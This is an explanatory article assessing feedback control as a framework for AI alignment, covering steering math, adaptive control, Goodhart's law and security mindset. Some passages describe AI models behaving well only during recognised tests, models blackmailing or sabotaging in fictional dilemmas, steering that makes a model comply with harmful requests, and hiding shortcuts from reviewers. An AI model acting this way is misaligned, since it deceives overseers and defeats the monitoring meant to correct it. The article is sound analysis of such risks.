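# Criticisms of control engineering as a model for AI alignment

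## What does it mean to steer an AI system by feedback?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. Control engineering is an older discipline. Control engineers keep a machine in a desired state by repeatedly measuring how far it has strayed and correcting it while it runs, as an autopilot does to hold an aircraft on course. Some AI researchers and, more recently, some control engineers think people could keep AI systems aligned the same way. Critics answer that AI models are too unlike aircraft for the method, or at least its guarantees, to apply. In this debate, "control" means steering by feedback. "AI control" is the name of a separate research programme to design safeguards for models that developers assume to be untrustworthy.

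### The parts of a loop

The usual classroom example of feedback control is the thermostat, which appears at the start of the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* course. The house is the plant, meaning the system to be steered. The occupant picks a set point, say 20 degrees. A thermometer is the sensor, and the furnace is the actuator, the part that can change the plant's state. The controller is the circuit that compares the reading with the set point and switches the furnace on or off. Open doors, cold nights and a room full of guests are disturbances, which are outside influences that push the temperature away from 20 degrees. The thermostat can correct for them without anyone predicting them. Delay is the time between a disturbance and the correction taking effect. It arises because the thermometer lags behind the air temperature and a cold furnace takes a while to warm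 a room.

Each part has a counterpart when the plant is an AI model.

| Part | Heated house | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The house | The model: its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal activity as it runs |
| Set point | 20 degrees | Aligned behaviour, under some definition |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Evaluations, monitoring, tools that inspect the model's internals |
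| Controller | Thermostat circuit | Developers, or software, choosing a correction from the readings |
| Actuator | Furnace | Further training, or direct edits to internal activity |
| Disturbance | Open doors, cold nights | New tasks and users, new training data, side effects of learning |
| Delay | Slow warming of the room | Time from a change in behaviour to a working correction |

Feedback can shrink an error that would otherwise grow. Let x be the error, meaning the plant's distance from its set point, and let u be the controller's correction. Suppose the error grows by 10% a step when nothing corrects it, so that x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t). Without correction, an error of 1 grows to about 6.7 after 20 steps. If the controller measures the error at every step and pushes back by half of it, then u(t) = −0.5x(t) and each step multiplies the error by 0.6. After 20 steps, the error is about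 0.00004.

In theory, a plan fixed in advance works as well as feedback if the starting error is known exactly. One push of −1.1 at the first step cancels an error of exactly 1. But if the error was really 1.01, a small error remains after the push. Without later measurements to correct it, that error grows to 0.07 after 20 steps and to about 138 after 100.

The loop also limits the error from disturbances that nobody predicted. Suppose a disturbance pushes the plant by up to 0.1 at every step, always in the most harmful direction. In the long run, the error still stays within 0.25. At that distance, the correction removes 0.125 per step, which equals the largest push (0.1) plus the error's own 10% growth (0.025).

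All this assumes the designer knows what effect the actuator has, and even then the loop can fail. If the error grows by 60% a step instead of the expected 10%, the same correction, which can offset growth of at most 50%, leaves it growing by 10%. Delay can also make the loop fail. A controller working from readings three steps old corrects at the wrong moments, and the error swings to 1.3, then −1.8, then 2.4, and keeps widening.

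### The case for the frame

In 2019, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah compared control with and without feedback, using the example of a self-driving car that must get from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Without sensors, the car could in principle follow steering commands computed beforehand from the exact weather, the friction of every stretch of road and the movements of every other car. In practice, small mistakes would compound until it crashed. A car with sensors only has to notice that it is drifting and steer back. Shah also noted that engineers can build feedback controllers, especially for motion tasks, that are guaranteed to reach the goal safely even if an adversary chooses the disturbances, as long as those disturbances have a maximum size. For example, the wind could blow from any direction, but only up to a certain strength. Without sensors, almost every plan would fail under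 some disturbance. The figure of 0.25 above is a toy version of such a guarantee, and it holds only because no shove exceeds 0.1. Critics who favour a security mindset, which means making safety rest on as few assumptions as possible, focus on bounds of this kind.

Shah criticized the hope of writing down, once, a complete account of what people want that would remain right in every future situation. In this version of the analogy, the disturbances are changes in human life and preferences as new technology arrives, and the feedback is new information about what people want. Shah claimed that any alignment proposal needs some channel for this information, though not necessarily a separate controller that nudges the AI every few moments. Shah also noted a limit of the analogy. The driver knows where Los Angeles is, but people do not fully know what they want from an advanced AI system, so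 they would be working out the set point while steering towards it.

In February 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge described a different feedback loop, one that corrects drift in the model's own values. Millidge was concerned with models that keep learning after release, and especially with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design or train more capable successors that do the same in turn. Millidge asks the reader to imagine a world whose engineers have never thought of feedback. They aim a rocket at Mars, fire it and let it coast. Turbulence and uneven thrust tilt it slightly on the way up, and it misses by millions of kilometres. Physicists in that world conclude that nobody can ever reach Mars, which is true for unsteered rockets. Real space agencies get there because they correct the course in flight.

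Millidge argues that much pessimism about alignment rests on the same assumption, that developers must load exactly the right values into an AI system before self-improvement begins and then hope that those values survive. Millidge agrees that this would almost certainly fail, but disagrees that developers have to attempt it.

One advantage of feedback, on this account, is that it can correct for a poor start. A rocket can still reach its target if it launches at a slightly wrong angle, but not if it is pointed at the ground. Similarly, a model would only need to start somewhere from which feedback can correct it. Millidge thinks some existing models, including Claude, may already meet this condition.

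Feedback also tolerates a poor model of the plant. Close to the set point, even a complicated system tends to respond to small pushes in rough proportion to their size, so a crude approximation is enough. Good corrections then keep the system in the region where the approximation holds. Millidge compares this to a proof by induction. The comparison is fair, and it includes the need for a first step, because the system has to start close to the set point. It must also never be disturbed enough to leave that region. The history of engineering gives some support to the claim that feedback can work without a good model. According to the University of Illinois course, James Watt patented a speed governor for steam engines in 1788, and England had more than 75,000 governors by the time James Clerk Maxwell published the first theory of them eighty years later, in 1868.

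Millidge's remaining claim is that controllers can be much simpler than the systems they control. A thermostat does not simulate the movement of air through a house. Hunger and thirst are crude signals, but they steer animals with elaborate brains tolerably well. If that pattern holds for AI, a weaker system that people trust might steer a far stronger one. This is the boldest of the claims, and the examples only partly support it. A thermostat can be simple because it only has to regulate one number, and the example doesn't show whether alignment can be reduced to regulating a handful of numbers.

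Millidge is explicit about what the method would need, and presents much of it as unfinished work:

- **Sensors.** Developers need tests that cover most of the ways in which a model's values could shift, and that run quickly. In principle they can observe nearly everything, since they hold the hardware, the code and the weights. Making sense of it would probably take large advances in interpretability, the study of how models work inside.
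- **Actuators.** The available corrections must together reach every direction in which the model might drift. They need not be precise, but they must push the right way. A dial marked "left" has to turn the craft left, and turning it further has to turn the craft more.
- **A defined target.** Someone has to specify the aligned state, and the distance from it, well enough for a computer to calculate both.
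- **Short delays.** Detection and correction must keep pace with the changes. Millidge is hopeful here, because developers could pause a self-improving system after each round, test it and correct it before the next. No rocket offers that chance.

Millidge would also start from a model that is already corrigible, meaning disposed to accept and assist correction by its overseers. The plan depends heavily on this, though in engineering a plant rarely helps its controller.

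### Control engineers adopt the frame

Perrier's *Out of Control* (2025) argued for bringing formal control theory into alignment, and by 2026 control engineers were describing alignment in their own vocabulary. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026), a survey in a control engineering magazine, treats alignment as keeping a plant (the system being controlled) inside safe limits or making it follow a set path. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots to behave. Developers first train a second network, the reward model, to imitate human preferences. The language model then produces text, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that later text scores higher. The language model is the plant, and the reward model supplies the feedback.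 *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop with human feedback as the signal and the learning algorithm as the controller.

Feedback control describes this kind of training well, but not perfectly. A thermostat has a target and stops heating when the room reaches, say, 20 degrees. The training corrects a whole reply once it is finished, and *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) observes that it has no reference except the reward itself. A higher reward always counts as better. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model, which discourages large changes but doesn't set a target at which to stop.

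Amo Alonso and Pavone count both retraining a model and correcting it while it runs as feedback. Retraining changes the model's weights slowly, while runtime corrections quickly change the internal activity behind a particular answer. They want more runtime correction because developers training a model can't list in advance every user, task and setting it will meet.

Their worked example is about as close to a thermostat as anyone has come inside a language model. As text passes through the model's layers, each layer produces a long list of numbers, h. Engineers fit a sensor to labelled examples, and it reads off one feature, such as negative sentiment, as a weighted sum: z = W·h + b. They choose a permitted range for z. Inside the range the controller does nothing. If z rises above the upper limit, the controller adds

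u = (z_max − z) W / ‖W‖²

to h, which is the smallest change that brings the reading back to the limit. With W = (3, 4), a reading of 15 and a limit of 10, the correction is (−0.6, −0.8), and the new reading is exactly 10. The controller repeats this at successive layers and never touches the weights. On Llama-3-8B, a small language model from 2024, the method reduced negativity while the text stayed about as natural as before. On a simulated robot it slowed the movements without lowering the rate of completed tasks.

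Other engineers steer from outside the model. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe a filter that removes unsafe words before the model can produce them, and a controller that adjusts a single extra token (a word-sized unit of text) at the front of each prompt to keep the output from turning toxic. For the second method, they show mathematically that, under mild technical assumptions, a toxicity classifier can serve as the basis of a safety controller for almost any setting of the model's weights. The result concerns the classifier's score, so its value depends on how accurately the classifier detects toxicity.

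Control theory also gives engineers a way to test whether an actuator is too weak. Amo Alonso and Pavone report a test in which a controller tried to set the formality of text from Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, using only turn-by-turn corrections in the conversation. After five turns, the formality levels it could reach from at least 90% of starting prompts covered barely half the range. An ordinary benchmark score would not have revealed this limit, which is useful to know before relying on a correction.

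The control approach therefore has working examples, some with proofs. They steer sentiment, toxicity, formality and the speed of a robot arm, each of which an engineer can reduce to a number and check. None of them keeps a model's values steady through a round of self-improvement, which is the use Millidge has in mind. Amo Alonso and Pavone say that their framework is far from finished, and that each controller they discuss was designed to work alone, with no method yet for coordinating several in one system. Critics doubt that control methods can keep a self-improving model's values steady. They argue that nobody has a good model of a controlled system that keeps changing, that an AI system may respond to the way people measure it, and that it may outgrow whoever corrects it.

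## Can feedback steer a system that nobody can model and that keeps changing?

Feedback is appealing partly because it can work without precise knowledge of the system. In the simple loop from the previous section, the error grew by 10% each step, and the controller applied a correction equal to half the error at the start of the step. Suppose each correction has b times its expected effect. Each step then multiplies the error by 1.1 − 0.5b, so the error shrinks for any b between 0.2 and 4.2. The loop would still work if corrections had a quarter of their intended strength, or four times it.

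But if the controller has the wrong sign for b, its corrections increase the error. When b = −1, each step multiplies the error by 1.6, so an error of 1 grows to about 12,000 after 20 steps, compared with 6.7 without a controller.

When there are several traits to steer, pushing each one the right way can still fail. Suppose a model has two traits that both drift like the error above, and that training which moves one also moves the other 90% as far in the same direction. The first trait is 1 too high and the second is 1 too low. The controller pushes the first down by 0.5, but its upward push on the second also raises the first by 0.45. That leaves a correction of 0.05 against a drift of 0.1. The same happens in reverse to the second trait, so both errors grow by 5% a step.

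A faulty sensor does damage that is harder to notice. Suppose the actuator works perfectly but the sensor always reads 1 too high. The loop settles at a true error of −1.25, where the sensor reads −0.25. A sound sensor would give the same readings if a steady disturbance of −0.1 were pushing the plant, so the readings don't reveal the fault. A controller that keeps adding corrections until the reading is zero still leaves a true error of −1. A set point that is 1 too low has the same effect, because the controller acts on the difference between the reading and the set point.

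### Objections to the rocket comparison

Readers raised several of these problems in reply to Millidge's essay, *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). One wrote that the target is vague, that nobody can reliably tell how close a model is to it, and that feedback can't fix this because a controller can't be more accurate than its measurements. The reader added that if developers could measure that distance well, they could simply train the model to reduce it and wouldn't need control theory.

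The last point is weak. Training a model to reduce a measured distance is itself a feedback loop, and it would still have to handle delay, weak actuators and new disturbances. But the complaint about the target and the instrument is still valid, and Millidge lists both among the things developers still need. Shah's caveat that people do not fully know what they want from an advanced AI system makes the problem worse, because it means they can't always give adequate feedback. Shah concluded that someone also has to manage the process by which people learn what they want, and listed manipulation as one of the dangers to that process.

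Another reader objected that space agencies know the physics of flight, whereas nobody knows the "relevant physics" of self-improvement, so nobody can plot a course that ends in good values. On this view, control theory is at best a framework, and learning the physics is the hard part. The loop tolerates a wide range of b, which partly answers the objection by supporting Millidge's claim that rough physics is enough near the set point. A third reader doubted that the system would stay near the set point, because self-improvement makes changes of finite size, small changes could have large effects, and capability thresholds could make past trends misleading.

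Jumps matter because real actuators have a maximum strength. If the controller in the loop can push by at most 0.5 a step, it can correct an error of 4.9, although the error takes 39 steps to fall to 1, but it can never correct an error of 5.1. Nobody knows where that boundary lies for an AI model, or how large a jump one round of self-improvement could cause. Millidge proposes first studying the likely disturbances on weaker systems and toy models.

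### Perrier's model

Perrier's *Out of Control* writes the missing dynamics down, at least for a toy case. The toy model has two equations, one for training and one for behaviour:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t)

y(t) = cᵀw(t) + v(t)

Here w is the list of the model's weights, u is the update that training applies, and ξ is the random noise from training on small batches of data. The second equation computes a single score y, such as toxicity, by multiplying each weight by a known number from the list c, summing the results, and adding measurement noise v. The aim is to keep y close to a target y*.

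The controller can't observe the weights directly in this set-up, so it estimates them from the scores with a Kalman filter, a standard method for inferring a hidden state from noisy readings. It then calculates the update from the estimate. Under a theorem called the separation principle, engineers can design the estimator and the controller separately and still get the lowest possible expected cost. Perrier concludes that the pair is jointly optimal.

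That result assumes linear dynamics, Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of known size, a penalty that rises with the square of the error, and a known c. It depends most on the last assumption. Knowing c means knowing how every weight affects the behaviour in question, which is roughly what interpretability researchers are trying to find out. In a real network, the values in c would also vary, because the effect of changing one weight depends on the other weights and on the prompt.

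The model has a problem even if all this is granted. Suppose a system has two weights, its score is their sum, and random noise of size 0.01 hits each weight separately at every step. The controller can hold the sum steady, but the score contains no information about the difference between the weights, so the difference drifts. After 10,000 steps it is typically about 1.4. The filter's uncertainty about the difference grows without limit, whereas the printed solution assumes that the uncertainty settles down. With many weights and one score, it settles only if the noise acts in a single direction. This drift is harmless if only the score matters, but if the difference affects some other behaviour, that behaviour drifts too while the score stays steady.

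The printed control law also leaves out the target, so it pulls the weights towards zero whatever y* is. Engineers would normally fix this by using the difference between the current weights and a target set of weights, but then somebody must already know what aligned weights look like.

Perrier anticipates the objection that AI models are too large, too nonlinear and too unpredictable for the mathematics of control theory, and replies that the theory has tools for uncertain systems as well as fully specified ones. Robust control allows for errors in the model, stochastic control allows for noise, and approximate models can still give useful safety bounds. Engineers already control robot swarms and complex networks, whose behaviour emerges from many interacting parts.

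This is a fair description of the tools, but each of them requires some prior knowledge of the system. Robust control guarantees performance for every model error within a bound, but the engineer has to supply that bound. In the simple loop, that means knowing that b lies between 0.2 and 4.2. Perrier's own list of future research begins with developing tractable but faithful models of how AI agents behave over time. Until someone has such a model, or at least a limit on how wrong a cruder one can be, the guarantees don't apply to AI agents.

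### How much ignorance feedback can survive

For some very simple plants, mathematicians have worked out the exact limit. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, studied a plant with a single state y, where

y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t).

The disturbance w is bounded and f can be almost anything. The result depends on how steep f is, meaning roughly how much one step can stretch the gap between two states. *Feedback Capacity over Networks* (2017) summarizes the result, which is that some feedback law can stabilize every such plant if the steepness is below 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91, and no law can if the steepness is at or above that value. This is quite encouraging for the control approach, because a controller with no model of f can stabilize the plant even when the gap between two states can nearly triple at every step.

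The limit is different when growth speeds up as the state gets larger. *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* (Liu, 2026) replaces f with a·yⁿ for positive y. If only a is unknown, feedback can stabilize the plant whenever n is below 4. If n is also uncertain, even within a tiny interval, the limit drops to 3√3/2, or about 2.6. Above that limit, every feedback law fails for some plant in the range, and the state grows faster than exponentially.

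One observation can't determine both the coefficient and the exponent. At y = 10, the plants y³ and 10y² both give 1,000. They differ at y = 100, where the first gives 1,000,000 and the second 100,000, but by then the state has grown tenfold. Liu shows, however, that the limit returns to 4 if the controller has a finite list of possible exponents.

Nobody has measured anything like n for an AI model's values, so these theorems can't be used to determine whether those values would drift slowly enough to steer. The theorems also assume easy conditions, in which the controller regulates a single number, measures it exactly and has exact information about the effects of its own corrections. They do show that the claim "feedback needs no model" holds only if the plant can't run away too fast while the controller is learning.

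### Controllers that learn the plant

Adaptive control is engineers' standard method for handling a plant that changes. It re-estimates the plant during operation and adjusts the controller to match. An aircraft, for example, gets lighter as it burns fuel, so a controller tuned for take-off may suit it badly hours later.

It can even correct the simple loop when the controller has the wrong sign for b. In one example, the error starts at 1 and b is −1, but the controller assumes b is 1. It pushes by −0.5, which should reduce the error to 0.6, but the error rises to 1.6. The controller compares this with the 1.1 predicted without a correction and calculates that b is −1. Its next push, of +1.76, brings the error to zero.

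Disturbances make this harder. After a push of 0.5, a disturbance of 0.1 makes the estimate of b wrong by 0.2. Once the error is small, the controller needs a push of only 0.01, and the same disturbance then makes the estimate wrong by 10. A controller that keeps the error small therefore learns very little about its plant, unless it deliberately disturbs the plant to measure the response.

By the end of the 1970s, engineers had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable under certain assumptions. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists the usual ones for one family of designs: the engineer knows the plant's delay, an upper limit on its complexity, and the sign of its response. The theory therefore assumed the same condition that Millidge requires of an actuator.

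In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) tested adaptive control on a simulated plant that responded gradually, as the controller's design assumed, but also had a fast, heavily damped component that the design ignored. Every real machine has some component like this.

When the target signal oscillated at 16.1 radians per second, the system became unstable within 20 seconds, but at 8 radians per second it did not. Engineers can avoid that failure by choosing a different target signal, but they can't choose the disturbances. Even with a constant target, a disturbance at 8 radians per second eventually destabilized the system. For a long time the output seemed to have settled into a small, steady oscillation, while one of the controller's internal parameters drifted until the controller failed.

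The drift came from the learning rule, which updated each parameter by multiplying the error by another signal from the loop and adding up the results over time. A persistent disturbance appears in both signals. A sine wave multiplied by itself is never negative, so the running total keeps climbing. As the parameters grow, the corrections get stronger and eventually set off the fast component that the designer ignored. Making the disturbance smaller only delays the failure, which takes four times as long if the disturbance is halved. Rohrs and colleagues advised engineers to use these controllers only with safeguards, such as a known stable controller to switch to.

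Adaptive control survived the episode. In a commentary printed with the paper, the control theorist Karl Åström described remedies already in use, such as adding small test signals or switching adaptation off when the data are uninformative, and summed them up as "don't fit a model to bad data". *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) lists more than a dozen works from the period on making adaptive controllers robust, and a timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) shows the repaired methods in wide industrial use. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that one standard repair, confining the learned parameters to a set range, keeps the system bounded for a class of plants that includes Rohrs's example.

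Both sides of the alignment debate can use this history. Engineers learned to control plants they had modelled incompletely, and AI developers have an unusually good safeguard because they can restore old weights. But the engineers found the fault in simulations of a plant whose every component they knew, and the later proof covers only a defined class of omissions. AI developers don't have a comparable description of what their tests leave out.

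### What today's actuators do

Of the actuators available for a model, direct edits to its internal activity look most like ordinary engineering. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) makes these edits with a PID controller, a type widely used in industry. The controller adds together three corrections, based on the present error, the error accumulated so far, and how fast the error is changing. The error is the average difference in internal activity between two sets of prompts, such as toxic and harmless ones. The controller treats the model's layers as time steps, so errors at earlier layers affect the corrections at later ones.

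On 1,000 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the method cut the share that a classifier marked as toxic from 4.17% to 0.51% for Gemma2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% for Llama3-8B, both small language models. Those reductions are about eightfold, but they were only three- to fivefold when other language models judged the text. The best earlier method, which uses only the proportional correction, did almost as well, with 3.23% against the new method's 2.90% on one of those judgements for Gemma. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by one or two points.

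Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, under bounds on how strongly each layer responds, the accumulated correction removes the part of a steady disturbance that the actuator can reach, but not the rest. Most of the feedback happens before anyone uses the model. Engineers calculate the corrections from averages over training prompts, and in the toxicity test the model adds the same corrections for every new prompt. If a new prompt disturbs the model in an unusual way, nothing measures the disturbance and adjusts the corrections. The same technique can also steer a model toward a harmful set point, and it made Llama3.1-8B comply with harmful requests on about 95% of test prompts.

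Further training is a blunter actuator with a wider reach. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They compared several kinds of training data:

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
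|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

All the corrections reduced misbehaviour on this test, but the size of the reduction was much harder to predict. The second and third rows use the same kind of dilemma and a similar amount of data, yet one cut misbehaviour by 7 percentage points and the other by 19. The advice data looked least like the test, but it matched the effect of a set of near-copies 28 times its size. Kutasov and colleagues describe several of these results as surprising. They found what worked by trying it and measuring the results, which is how feedback is supposed to work when nobody has a model of the system.

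Training on near-copies of the test did not improve scores on separate automated audits, which cover other kinds of misbehaviour. This is the two-weight problem in a real system, because developers held one score where they wanted it while behaviour that the score didn't cover stayed as it was. The advice data did improve the audit scores. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs also carried over to very different situations, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Those improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

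Some actuators change behaviour broadly, but developers can't assume that a given one will. Anthropic trained one released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on near-copies of the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrations of good behaviour are often not enough, and that combining them with the principles behind the behaviour seems to work best.

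Developers are also starting to automate the search for corrections, which would shorten the delay in the feedback loop. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that worked on ten known alignment failures, with encouraging early results. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and a model that keeps learning would face that kind of disturbance constantly.

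## What happens when the system responds to the way it is measured?

An AI model's behaviour can depend on how it is measured, unlike a gust of wind, which is unaffected by an aircraft's instruments. This can happen in two ways. Training can favour whatever scores well on a test, including behaviour that only looks good on the test. A model can also work out how its developers test and correct it, and plan around those methods.

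Disturbance, selection and anticipation require different responses. A controller can deal with a disturbance by measuring and correcting again. When training selects for high scores on a flawed test, more correction can make things worse. When the system being controlled anticipates the controller, a controller that makes the best choice at every step can do worse than one that follows a fixed rule.

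### Selection for high scores

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people make it a target. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a model's possible behaviours exploits a flaw in a test, and only these exploits earn a perfect score. A tester who samples one behaviour at random will almost never see an exploit. A training process that tries 1,000 behaviours and keeps the top scorer has a 63% chance of selecting one, and a process that tries 10,000 is almost certain to. The faulty sensor in the previous section was always wrong by the same amount, but here the error grows because the loop steers the model towards the behaviours that the test measures least accurately.

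The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point about computer security in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue published in 2017 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 bits. There are then 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, that is only one input in 10²³⁰⁰. A computer that had tried a billion random inputs a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10²⁷, and would almost certainly have found none that cause trouble.

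An attacker who understands the program might find an input that makes it fail, because they can use the result of each attempt to choose the next. For example, an eight-letter password has about 209 billion possibilities. If the login screen shows whether each letter is right, an attacker can work out the password one position at a time, with at most 26 guesses for each position and 208 in total.

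One character in the dialogue concludes that the programmer is in a battle of wits with a cleverer opponent. The other replies that this is almost right, but that the optimization matters more than the adversary. If no input makes a program misbehave, it is safe from an attacker of any intelligence, but if some inputs do, any process that selects for them puts it at risk, even if nobody means harm. The argument therefore applies to AI training, which has no intentions but adjusts a model towards higher scores. The numbers are only an illustration, and nobody knows what share of an AI model's possible behaviours would fool a given test, or how easily training would find them.

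Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, adds that ordinary testing fixes the bugs that ordinary users run into but misses those that appear only when something is searching for them. Feedback has the same weakness, because it corrects only the errors it measures. But the sequel also accepts that fixing bugs as they turn up is a sensible plan for software that can't destroy anything important when it fails. By that reasoning, developers can rely more on feedback when they could recover from a failure their tests missed.

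### Removing assumptions instead of blocking attacks

Yudkowsky calls the usual response to such threats "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. Security mindset also involves looking for mistakes in one's own assumptions. The dialogue's main example is a file of users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that an attacker will read the file, so they hide it in a protected part of the disk and then encrypt it. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a password, so it must store the key, and an attacker can steal the key too.

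Hiding more keys doesn't help much, because an attacker's chances of finding each one aren't independent. If they were, and each was one in ten, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million. But someone who has found the first two keys has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can get the other five the same way.

A programmer with security mindset has the computer store a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. The hash is a scrambled version that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they type and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file still has nothing that the login screen will accept. The programmer should still protect the file in case the hash has a flaw, but the system's safety no longer depends on the file staying secret.

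MIRI's dialogue applies this to AI by advising developers never to run a search that will hurt them if it succeeds. A developer who relies on monitoring to stop a model from finding harmful plans is assuming that the monitoring will always be good enough. Yudkowsky would rather build a model that doesn't look for such plans. That is a reasonable aim, but the dialogue doesn't explain how to achieve it, and AI has no known equivalent of the password hash.

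### When the plant anticipates the controller

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that optimal control theory is the wrong tool for economic planning. The theory works when a system's next state depends only on its present state and on past and present policy, but in an economy, people's decisions also depend on the policy they expect in future. In one of their examples, it may be best if nobody builds houses on a flood plain and the government builds no dams. But if people know that the government will protect any houses that exist there, they will build them, and the government will then build the dams.

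A simplified version of their inflation example shows how the best choice at each step can lead to a bad result. Let p be inflation and e the inflation that people expect. The planner wants to minimize the loss

L = p²/2 − 2(p − e).

The first term is the cost of inflation. The second is the benefit of surprise inflation, which temporarily raises employment. If the planner treats e as fixed, the slope of the loss is p − 2, so the best choice is p = 2 whatever the value of e.

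| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |

When people expect no inflation, the planner gains by choosing p = 2. Once they foresee this choice, they expect 2, so the surprise disappears and the loss is 2. Going back to zero would then bring a loss of 4 until expectations caught up, so a planner who considers each year separately stays at 2. If the planner had been bound in advance to p = 0 and the public had believed it, the loss would have been 0.

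The public in this example only has to predict correctly what the planner will do; it doesn't have to be hostile. The result also doesn't rule out feedback. Many countries have since given an independent central bank an inflation target. The bank still uses feedback, adjusting interest rates when inflation strays from the target, but it has committed itself to a rule that people can rely on.

An AI model would be in the public's position if it could predict that its developers would retrain it after a failed test. Safety engineers already include this possibility when they analyze control loops. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which finds hazards by examining each part of a control loop. In one scenario, the controller believes that tests have confirmed a model's alignment,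 but the model recognizes the tests, behaves well during them, and pursues its own goals when it is unlikely to be caught. The paper also considers an AI system that has its own model of the human controller, and one that manipulates the information it sends back.

The analysis gives developers a list of things to check, but not a sensor that a deceptive model can't fool. Barrett and colleagues state that their framework doesn't attempt to address alignment, and they leave open whether it would work for AI systems at least as capable as people.

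### Is training an opponent?

In 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that Yudkowsky's comparison with computer security is misleading. Attackers adapt, so a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks today may soon block almost none. But if a technique produces a model with good values 99% of the time, the training algorithm won't change to defeat the technique. Pope therefore considers such a technique very close to a full solution, and expects most problems that arise when alignment methods are applied to new kinds of AI system to be ordinary engineering problems.

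Pope accepts that users search for prompts that make models misbehave, but points out that a chatbot doesn't steer its own ordinary conversations towards such prompts. People aren't perfectly robust either, since enough pain or exhaustion could make almost anyone behave badly. Pope thinks the important question is whether a person or an AI system tries to avoid situations that would undermine its values.

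Pope also warns against borrowing intuitions from rocket science. Engineers can often double the size of an AI model, change nothing else, and still have it work, whereas a rocket with fuel tanks twice the size may explode. This is an argument for optimism, but it also weakens the rocket comparison that Millidge used to argue for feedback.

One reader replied that training may be neutral, but it still searches for a program that scores well, and the program it finds may be able to think about its overseers. Whether the program works against them depends on the data and scoring rule that developers chose. The reader thinks most choices would not produce an aligned system, so developers need a security mindset when making them. The reader also asked whether techniques that work on a system that isn't thinking about them will still work on one that is.

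Pope agreed that a misaligned AI system would be an adversary, and that developers should avoid creating one. Yudkowsky also wants to avoid this, so they disagree about how likely training is to produce one by accident. Pope's 99% figure is reassuring as long as the failures score no better than the successes. If the other 1% score higher, a developer who trains 100 models and keeps the top scorer has a 63% chance of choosing a failure, even without an adversary.

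### Control theory for opponents

In reply to the objection from Goodhart's law, Perrier's *Out of Control* argues that the problem affects every method based on optimization, and that control theory has tools for adversarial conditions, including minimax and game-theoretic control. A minimax controller chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The guarantees against bounded disturbances in the first section use the same worst-case reasoning.

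Suppose a model can hide a shortcut in its code or in its written report, and a reviewer only has time to check one of them. If the reviewer tosses a coin to choose, they will catch the shortcut half the time. This holds even if the model is told about the coin toss, and the reviewer doesn't need to know the model's goal. But the guarantee covers only the hiding places the reviewer has considered. If the model can also hide the shortcut in the test data, and the reviewer hasn't thought of that, the chance of catching it there is zero.

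Other game-theoretic methods require even more information. Perrier's equations for two interacting AI systems specify each system's objective, its permitted actions and how the systems affect each other. But developers don't know the objective of an AI model that may be misaligned. Perrier acknowledges part of this problem by planning future research on guarantees under "well-defined assumptions about AI capabilities and adversarial behaviour".

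Developers can sometimes make the list of moves complete by restricting what a model can do. A model without internet access can't create accounts on real websites unless it escapes its restricted environment. Perrier includes limits on permitted actions among the available tools. These limits make the guarantee more credible but the model less useful.

### What recent models have done

The clearest evidence of selection comes from an accident at Google. Developers can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to this reasoning. Training therefore put pressure on the sensor, the written reasoning, as well as on the behaviour.

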